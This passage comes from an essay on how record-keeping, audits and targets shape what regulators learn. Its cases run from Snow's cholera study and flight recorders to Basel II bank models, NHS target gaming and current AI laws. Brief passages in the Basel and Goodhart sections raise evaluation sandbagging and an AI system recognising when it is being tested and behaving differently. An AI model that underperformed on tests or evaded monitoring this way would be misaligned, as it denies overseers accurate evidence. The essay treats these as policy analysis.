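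The order of events is clearer in nineteenth-century Chile, which vom Hau and colleagues studied. In the 1830s the Chilean census reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and a land register covered about 12,000 rural properties. The government opened a statistics office with a handful of officials in 1847 and borrowed birth and death records from the Catholic Church. In 1874 it completed a register that included urban property for the first time, and four years later it began to tax that property. Landowners had feared that better statistics would mean higher taxes, but their national association later helped collect farming figures because its members wanted more predictable prices.

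France had less success with a much bigger project, a survey of the country's land that the government began after the Revolution to share the tax burden more fairly. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (Degrave, 2026) compares 2,697 cantons, or small administrative districts, which surveyors reached at different times over about forty years. It finds that the survey did not raise revenue overall and reduced it in the short run. In the long run, places that the central government had surveyed did collect more tax. After Napoleon fell, the government handed control of the survey to local authorities, and landowners had more influence over how surveyors recorded their land. Cooperation from the people being recorded can help, as it did in Chile, but it also gives them a chance to distort the record.

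The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in Liberia, described in *Becoming Legible to the State*, in which Okunogbe randomly varied the property tax notices that owners received. When a notice included the owner's name, a photograph of the property and the penalties for not paying, the share who paid rose from 2 percent to almost 10 percent. Legibility made a difference here, but it was combined with a threat. The experiment also measured a benefit to the treasury, which may or may not have benefited the owners.

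### Tracing cholera through death records

Death records helped the people they described more directly. England and Wales began registering deaths in 1837. The General Register Office's *Guide to death certificates* lists the main columns, including the date and place of death, the person's name, age and occupation, the cause, and who reported the death. Registration relied on doctors to give the cause honestly. In *General Registration of Diseases* (1837), the heads of three medical bodies pledged to give "an authentic name of the fatal disease" in every case and urged other practitioners to do the same.

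Officials published the London figures weekly. Knowing the date and cause of each death, they could follow an epidemic as it grew. *The Health of London* (1854), a summary of one weekly return, gives cholera deaths for the first six weeks of that summer's epidemic as 5, 26, 133, 399, 644 and 729. Without relying on diagnoses, officials could also estimate how many extra people were dying. Based on earlier years and population growth, they expected 1,224 deaths from all causes in the sixth week, but there were 1,833, an excess of 609.

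The register didn't record what water people drank, but it did record where they died, which let the physician John Snow find out who had supplied their water. Snow thought people caught cholera by swallowing it, though most doctors blamed bad air. Two companies sold water in much of south London, and because they had once competed, their pipes often ran down the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river contained the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upstream of the sewage. Neighbours with similar houses and incomes were therefore drinking different water, which made the situation close to a controlled experiment.

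*Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) describes how Snow took the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went to the houses. Many residents didn't know which water company supplied them, so he asked for receipts or tested the water for salt. Dry weather had drawn seawater up the river, and Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained about forty times as much salt as Lambeth's. Of the deaths in the first four weeks, he traced 286 to houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 14 to houses supplied by Lambeth. Over the whole epidemic, cholera killed about 160 in every 10,000 of Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 27 in every 10,000 of Lambeth's.

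Some of these figures came from district registrars. Snow had shown his early results to William Farr, who ran the statistics at the General Register Office. While the epidemic was still going on, Farr told the registrars to start recording the water supply at each house where someone died of cholera, an important fact that the office's form had lacked. They managed to do so for more than three-quarters of the deaths.

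The government's General Board of Health later repeated the comparison by matching the companies' lists of customers against the register of deaths. It found 125 deaths per 10,000 for Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for Lambeth, a much smaller gap than Snow had found. Snow argued that this was because house numbers in the area were missing, repeated or out of order, and poor tenants often gave the registrar the wrong number. He usually had to call at two or three houses before he found the right one. Since most of the deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes moved a death from that company to Lambeth, which made their death rates look more alike. Tidier house numbers, the sort of thing Scott's officials wanted, would have helped, but without them Snow had to ask people who knew their own street.

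Even good records didn't settle the argument. *A rivalry of foulness*, by Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, recounts that the Board of Health gathered a huge amount of information about the epidemic yet rejected Snow's conclusions. Eyler, in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, found that contemporaries regarded Snow's work as ingenious but flawed, and preferred Farr's earlier work, which allowed for many causes. Southwark and Vauxhall's switch to cleaner water can't be credited to Snow's evidence either, because Parliament had already ordered such moves in 1852. *Progress of Sanitary Legislation* reports that the company had nearly finished the works that would let it draw from Hampton, further upstream.

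The records paid off more clearly later. By January 1857, according to the notice *Annual Report of the Registrar-General*, Farr supported the view that impure water spread cholera. When the disease returned in 1866, it killed 89 in every 10,000 people in Poplar, in the East End, against 18 in London as a whole. Farr quickly linked the East End deaths to a single water company, and investigators found that it had supplied water from uncovered reservoirs. The records had much the same columns as before, but officials now knew what to look for because they had a theory of how cholera spread.

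The register also had gaps that could hide harm. Stillbirths did not have to be registered until 1926, and a parliamentary committee learned in 1893 that this let people misrepresent how a baby had died, according to UK Parliament's history of the subject.

### Recording a flight without changing it

Commercial aviation gets its information from flight recorders, accident investigations and pilots. From 1958, American regulators required recorders on large airliners that flew above 25,000 feet. The early ones scratched lines on metal foil to show altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Newer airliners in the United States must record at least 88 kinds of measurement, including the positions of the controls. A separate recorder picks up voices and other sounds in the cockpit.

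A flight recorder needs a few sensors and a strong box, and adding one doesn't require pilots to fly or engineers to build wings in a particular way. Regulators make many rules about both, so aviation as a whole isn't an example of monitoring without intervention. But those rules are meant to make flight safe, and engineers didn't have to design simpler aircraft to make their behavior recordable.

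As with the death register, a missing field can do harm. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. Its recorder did not log the position of the rudder, and investigators at first couldn't determine the cause. In 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132. That recorder didn't log the rudder either. It took a third incident in 1996, which the crew survived and could describe, for investigators to conclude that a valve could jam and push the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. The regulator then required airlines to record more measurements and replace the faulty rudder controls. Here the record did lead to a redesign, but the purpose was to remove a fault rather than to make the aircraft easier to inspect.

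In the United States, the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975. It can't write rules or fine anyone, but it publishes its findings and makes recommendations, including to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to reply. The separation matters because the FAA's own decisions sometimes contribute to accidents. Under the international standard for accident investigation, which dates from 1951, it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

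Recorders and investigators are most useful after a crash, when it's too late to save the passengers. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

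The FAA responded by inviting people to report near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, then publish warnings and a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. If reports of runway mix-ups double, there may be more mix-ups, or pilots may just be more willing to report them.

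Airlines also download recorder data from ordinary flights to look for patterns such as approaches that are too fast. Pilots had reason to worry about this kind of monitoring. When the Australian scientist David Warren proposed a cockpit voice recorder in the 1950s, his country's pilots' union attacked it as a spy in the cockpit. Pilots' objections have influenced the rules. American law restricts the public release of cockpit recordings, and airlines commonly agree with unions that only a few people may find out which crew was on a flight.

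Flying became much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety* (2024) that a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly a 39-fold improvement. It's impossible to say how much of that came from better records, because engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in simulators, and cockpits gained devices that warn of high ground. Jet travel had also become much safer during the 1960s, before NASA began collecting reports. The rudder case is stronger evidence than the trend, because it's hard to see how anyone would have known to replace that valve without the investigation.

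Records can also go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety board soon found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA already had access to data that showed the danger.

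### What set the successes apart

The table compares these two cases with the failures in the previous section.

| Case | Observed or rebuilt? | When did errors reach the rule-maker? | Could those affected object? | Did the record bring a charge or penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce forests | Rebuilt | After decades | Villagers had little say | Not mainly |
| Window tax | Observed | Slowly, as revenue hid the harm | Owners could, tenants barely | Yes, a tax |
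| Tanzanian villages | Rebuilt | Slowly, if at all | Hardly | Officials used force anyway |
| London deaths | Observed | Within weeks, for the missing water column | Doctors could, the poor barely | No |
| American aviation | Observed | Often within a few years | Yes, through unions | Sometimes, with protection for honest reports |

One advantage of observation is that it's easy to correct. Farr could add a question to a form in August and have answers that autumn, whereas a forester who planted the wrong tree might wait eighty years to find out. An authority that only observes also doesn't need to understand a system well enough to redesign it, much as a drug regulator can approve a medicine on its trial results without knowing exactly how it works. But observation can still do harm. Although Parliament never ordered anyone to brick up a window, people did so because it taxed the windows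 an assessor could see.

AI logs are like flight recorders in that a developer can record what a model received and did without building a simpler model. The logs will probably be harder to use, though. Investigators could interpret a rudder's position because engineers know what a rudder does, but nobody understands most of the numbers inside a large neural network that well.

Letting people object helps in some cases and not in others. Pilots' distrust of the FAA led to a better reporting system, and Chilean landowners improved the statistics once they saw a use for them, but French landowners could use their influence to protect themselves from the tax collector. In London, the poor tenants in Southwark had the most at stake but almost no say in how officials kept the register. It still worked for them because they had no reason to hide a death from cholera and good reason to want its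 cause found. The water companies did have something to hide, and the Board of Health got their customer lists by order of the Home Secretary.

Authorities may sometimes have good reason to use records to punish. In Liberia, the threat of a penalty helped make the tax notices work. But the government already had the owner's name and a photograph of the house, which the owner couldn't easily take back. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain may be the only person who knows why, and can keep quiet about it. An AI company is often in a similar position because it holds most of the evidence about its own near misses. If a regulator fines every company that reports one, it will probably hear about fewer of them.

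## What happened when regulators relied on models and measures they could audit?

Bank regulators rely heavily on what banks report about themselves. From 2007, they let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans were, once supervisors had examined and approved each model. A bank that reported more risk had to fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. This case is closer to AI than forests or windows are, because regulators had to assess a model, and the bank that built it understood it best.

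### How Basel II let banks use their own models

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and other creditors. The rest comes from shareholders and is called capital. When borrowers default, shareholders take the losses first, so more capital makes a bank safer. But banks tend to want less of it, partly because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue let them borrow cheaply even when they take big risks.

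The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, agreed on the first common minimum for bank capital in 1988. Under Basel I, a bank sorted its assets into a few broad classes, multiplied each by a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100 percent, and had to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of the total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, however sound the company was. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, banks had a reason to pick the riskier loans in each class.

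Basel II let large banks use their own models instead. For each borrower, the bank estimated the probability of default within a year, and the Committee's formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. In an advanced version, the bank also made other estimates, such as how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors required a bank to show that it had already used a model for at least three years, and then to check it every year and correct it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults.

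Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without security. The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives the weights below for a standard loan of this kind. The last column is the loan multiplied by the weight and then by 8 percent.

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
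| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €9.19 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €11.99 million |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it needs €1.82 million less capital, although nothing about the company has changed. With the same capital, it could make about a third more loans like this one. Each percentage point cut from the estimate saves more capital when the borrower already looks safe. Lowering an estimate from 5 percent to 2 percent, a cut six times as large, saves only €2.80 million.

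### Estimates that counted and estimates that didn't

Germany accidentally created a good test of whether banks gave in to this temptation. Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank used its own models to calculate capital requirements for some loans and fixed weights for others. It reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirement.

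Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied these loans using the German central bank's register, which covers loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach. Their main comparison is between two of these banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year, where only one bank's estimate was used to set its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the same default risk, since a company that defaults on one loan is normally in default on all of them. The estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than the others.

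The default estimates from banks' own models were also too low. From 2008 to 2012, banks put the average chance of default at 1.8 percent for loans under these models, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the loans defaulted each year. For loans still under fixed weights, the average estimate was 2.6 percent and the default rate was between 1.9 and 2.6 percent. The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, because the same 45 banks made both sets of estimates in the same years.

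The gap was larger where banks had more to gain. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent, about nine times as high. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. That figure may be somewhat too high, because most of it comes from the safest quarter, and sorting loans by the bank's own estimate puts honest underestimates in that group too. But sorting can't explain why the average estimate across all the loans was too low every year.

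The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky. They charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on them, compared with 7.9 percent on loans under fixed weights. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, and most of the problem seems to have come from new loans. Among loans under the banks' own models, the models underestimated defaults by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. One likely reason is that some inputs are matters of judgement. A loan officer who doubts a company's managers can leave those doubts out, and the approved model will produce a lower estimate of default risk even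 though no one has altered the model.

So supervisors learned less from approving a model than they might have thought. The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky slightly better than the unapproved ones did, and would have done well on a test of ranking. To check the predicted default probabilities, a supervisor had to wait for defaults, which are rare among safe borrowers. Suppose a bank reports a default rate of 0.06 percent on 200 loans whose true rate is 0.53 percent. If defaults are independent, there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9947²⁰⁰) that none of the loans defaults in a given year and the supervisor sees nothing wrong. Researchers could find the bias because they had hundreds of thousands of observations.

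An AI developer would be in much the same position as these banks if it tested its own models for dangerous abilities and the results decided how many safeguards it had to add. It could get lower scores without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into getting the best performance out of a model on tests it hoped the model would fail. The German study suggests checking for this by collecting the same measurement where nothing depends on it and seeing whether the two agree.

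The Basel Committee has since restricted the approach but kept it. Its current rules don't let banks use a default probability below 0.05 percent for companies, and they bar the advanced version for some borrowers. The minimum alone wouldn't have closed much of the German gap, because the average estimate for the safest quarter was already above it.

### The case for a cruder rule

In a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators should rely much less on complex bank models. They pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. They thought bank regulators had been trying to solve the equations instead. The Basel rules grew from 30 pages in Basel I to 347 in Basel II and 616 in Basel III. A large bank's models might contain several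 million parameters, but a typical credit model drew on only 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one full crisis cycle.

Their statistical argument is that a model with many adjustable numbers and little data will overfit, matching accidents of the past as well as real patterns, and then predict badly. In one study they cite, splitting money equally between assets did better than using an optimizing formula unless the formula had about 250 years of data.

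The simple rule for banks is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk. Haldane and Madouros compared it with the risk-weighted Basel ratio for about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the crisis. Before the crisis, the Basel ratios of those 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the other banks, but their leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

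However, among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks already had to meet one and had responded by buying riskier assets. The second explanation is a problem for their proposal, because in much of the world the leverage ratio was not yet a binding rule before the crisis. The ratio may have predicted failure well partly because few banks were managing it.

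They also tested a model that used five kinds of information about American banks. When they fitted it to random samples of 100 banks, it predicted failures outside the sample less accurately than any single indicator did, and less accurately even than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. This supports their warning about small samples, but the test was hard because only about 5 percent of the banks failed, so a typical sample gave the model about five failures to learn from. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a later Bank of England paper, concludes more cautiously that simple methods can sometimes do better, especially when data are limited or extreme events are unusually common.

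A leverage ratio also gives banks a reason to take more risk. Under Basel III's 3 percent minimum, a bank with €100 million of assets must hold €3 million of capital, however safe those assets are. Under the 8 percent risk-weighted rule, €3 million is also enough for €100 million of assets with a risk weight of 37.5 percent. The bank could therefore replace its safest assets with riskier ones, up to that weight, and earn more without needing more capital.

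Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2024), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, accept that a leverage ratio leads the banks it constrains to take more risk, but argue that the extra capital should more than make up for it. In slides from 2015, they estimated that these banks increased their risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2 percent of total assets. They thought the chance of serious trouble would fall significantly even if the increase reached 6 percent.

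Haldane and Madouros had anticipated the objection and suggested giving the two ratios more equal standing. That seems right, because a bank that has to meet both can't satisfy the regulator just by lowering its risk estimates or just by switching to riskier assets. But each rule still has its weakness, and a bank can look for assets that do well on both.

### American guidance on checking models

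In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check the models they use for lending, trading or any other purpose. It asked banks to keep a list of their models and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. Reviewers were to validate a model by examining the reasoning and data behind it, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

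The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, were independent of its builders, and had enough influence to get it changed. It didn't require banks to build simpler models. According to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies copied the guidance because nobody else had published anything as concrete.

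It is hard to tell how many losses the guidance prevented, but validation didn't always work. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new risk model for its investment office, whose London traders were building up huge positions. The office had just exceeded a risk limit, and the new model brought it back under by roughly halving its measured risk. The bank later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum where the modeller had intended an average. The positions lost about $6 billion. JPMorgan had a review group, documents and a formal approval, but the reviewers had little time and the traders' side of the bank badly wanted the model.

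On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that they expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still discusses validation, monitoring and governance, but it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it. The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's error involved arithmetic about that basic, but the statistical model that contained it would still count as a model.

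The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that other AI models are still covered. The guidance would therefore normally apply to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to a language model that summarizes their files for a loan officer. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In the meantime, banks are left to sort out many of the problems themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026).

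One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that reviewers can compare a credit model's predictions with later defaults, while a chatbot's answers often have no single outcome to check them against. Rules written for credit models might just produce a lot of paperwork if applied to chatbots. Still, the guidance now provides the least direction on some of the systems that are hardest for a bank to check.

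### Faster ambulances, and clocks that stopped at eight minutes

English hospitals give better evidence of what happens when a measure comes with strong penalties. From 2001 the government rated each National Health Service trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, on about 50 kinds of targets and published the ratings. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" in *What's measured is what matters* (2006).

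Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did. The number of people waiting more than nine months for admission to hospital fell from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 percent, but by 2003 the worst managed nearly 70 percent.

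The rest of the United Kingdom provides a rough comparison, because it had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met the ambulance target, although all four countries had adopted it.

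Some of the improvement was false. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A graph of response times should fall gradually after its peak, but in these trusts it had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and put anything from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of emergency calls in that category.

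Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits in emergency departments. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances to answer calls. Patients admitted in an emergency were supposed to get a bed within 12 hours, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

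The worst documented harm occurred in care that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which is probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. But there is some evidence that much of it was. The 6,000 adjusted records that auditors found, spread over several years, are few compared with the fall in long waits, though there were surely others they missed. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but hospitals were probably both improving and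 overstating their performance.

Bevan later defended the system more firmly, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS* (2009) that the targets led to real improvements in care. A London School of Economics summary of his research says targets with penalties can work if they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, which is odd because staff in a third of the trusts seem to have altered theirs. Perhaps a target can do a lot of good even when people cheat, provided that it measures something patients care about and there is plenty of room for real improvement.

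### Goodhart's law

These cases are often cited as examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood explain that people change their behaviour when they know the authorities will use the data to control them. In the 1980s the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and the policy's failure became a standard example of the law. In a stronger, popular version of the law, any measure is useless once it becomes a target.

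The German loans support Goodhart's version well, but neither they nor the English hospitals support the popular version. The same German banks' estimates were about right or slightly too cautious when nothing depended on them, but too low when capital depended on them. The estimates remained useful for ranking borrowers, so the pattern weakened without collapsing. In English hospitals, waiting times fell while the records became less reliable.

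The evidence from both countries suggests that measures go wrong when people who stand to gain from a better number have some control over how it is produced and outsiders can't easily check it. Merely having to report a number did little harm in the German data. This matters for AI rules because a regulator may want to use the same test result both to learn about a model and to decide whether a company can release it, and using it for the release decision can make it a less reliable guide to the model.

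Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths could have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold that would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below it, while some innocent doctors would have crossed it by chance. A test that works on old data may therefore fail against someone who knows about it. The same could be true of an AI system that can tell when it is being tested.

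### Do audits end up certifying paperwork?

The accounting scholar Michael Power worried about a different failure, in which an audit finds everything in order because the organization has learned to produce what auditors look for. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public bodies. Auditors can't repeat a surgeon's or a teacher's work, so they mostly check whether the organization has systems for controlling its own quality. Organizations then set up systems that are easy to audit. The paperwork may have little to do with the real work, or people may change their work to suit the paperwork. Either way, the audit reassures the public without good grounds.

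JPMorgan's approved spreadsheets fit this description. The German models also fit it to some extent, since they passed a demanding approval process and still produced estimates that were too low. The hospital ratings fit it too. One study that Bevan and Hood cited found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care, and a hospital with the top rating could contain a scandalously poor service.

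But other evidence from the hospitals counts against the idea that auditing is mainly a ritual. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked the figures reported by 41 trusts against the trusts' own records. It found errors in at least one measure at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. England had plenty of inspectors, but few checked whether the numbers were true. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and want more auditing of that kind. Power's book explains how audits become empty better than it shows how often this happens. He has since qualified his argument in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), which says that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organization's values and may even add value.

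An AI audit that only confirms a company has a properly signed policy on testing for bias reveals very little about its software. An auditor can find out whether the company's reported error rate is correct by rerunning a sample of past decisions.

It also helps if the company doesn't know when the auditor is coming. From 1869, American banks had to file reports on surprise dates so that they couldn't tidy up their accounts beforehand. Bevan and Hood recommend making checks on hospitals less predictable too, and visiting in person more often, because staff talk to visitors. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from someone who worked there. In the 1990s, staff at a Bristol hospital were distressed by how many children were dying after heart surgery. Bevan and Hood think a visiting inspector might have discovered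 the problem, even though statistics alone would have missed it.

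## What do AI laws require, and what have they produced so far?

An auditor can rerun a company's tests or visit unannounced only if the law allows it. AI laws mostly start with the easier step of making companies describe their own systems. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it makes visible | To whom | Design or disclosure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US loan refusals | Main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Disclosure, with some effect on design | In force since the 1970s |
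| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation, logs, instructions, the AI's part in a decision | Authorities, organizations using the system, people affected | Both | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | Safety plans, risk assessments, serious incidents | The public, or state officials only | Disclosure | California's since January 2026, New York's from January 2027 |
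| China's algorithm registry | How an algorithm works, and the company's own assessment | Mainly the state | Both | In force since March 2022 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool favours each sex and race | The public | Disclosure | Enforced since July 2023 |

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that rejects an applicant must normally tell her the specific main reasons within 30 days, or tell her how to ask for them. Lawyers call this an adverse-action notice. The lender must give the reasons it actually used, and can't just write that she fell short of a qualifying score. A lender whose network relied on a phone's battery level, as in the earlier example, would break this rule if it gave income as the reason.

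The reasons are easy to find with an old-fashioned scorecard, because each answer on the form earns points and the lender lists the answers that lost the applicant the most. A neural network provides no such list, so the lender has to estimate which inputs mattered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they couldn't use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons. The bureau and other agencies repeated the general point that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to anything else in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024).

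So a disclosure rule can limit model design, because a lender that can't give true reasons for the model's decisions shouldn't use it. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the rule does this. Bank examiners can check a sample of notices, but otherwise each notice goes only to one applicant, who can't compare it with the model.

### What Europe requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, more directly regulates how companies build AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, lending, welfare and policing, and the safety components of some products. The company that develops such a system must write technical documentation for the authorities and build the system to log events automatically.

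Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by overriding or stopping it. Article 86 lets a person who is seriously affected by a decision ask the organization that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

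Articles 13 and 14 affect the design more than the logging requirement does, but they don't require an interpretable model. A company could sell a large neural network with good instructions and a confidence score for each output, and argue that this is transparent enough. Whether that argument works will depend largely on technical standards that European standards bodies are still developing. A company that follows these "harmonised standards" is legally presumed to comply, and for most high-risk uses it can check its own compliance without an outside auditor.

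The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone them so that the standards would come first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

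Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only delayed the requirements for high-risk systems and left their excessive demands in place. The delay seems sensible, since companies can't build to an unfinished standard. But it also means there will be no evidence for another year on whether Articles 13 and 14 improve oversight.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Companies must also mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

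Much of the information disclosed under the high-risk rules will go to officials and to the organizations that use AI, and the public will get little more than entries in an EU database. The claimant's explanation will come from the organization that decided against her, and Article 86 gives her no right to see the records behind it. The Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which could be too short for someone who appeals late.

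Europeans have a related right under the EU's data protection law, and a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court indicates what a useful explanation might contain. An Austrian woman had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the check had used and how, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that an explanation could include how far different data would have changed the result.

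### What the largest developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or its developer losing control of it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

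SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for AI models. It replaced a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped that bill's requirement for a way to shut a model down completely. They also dropped its outside audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

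The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A promise of 200 hours of testing by outside experts is much easier to break than a promise to "conduct appropriate testing."

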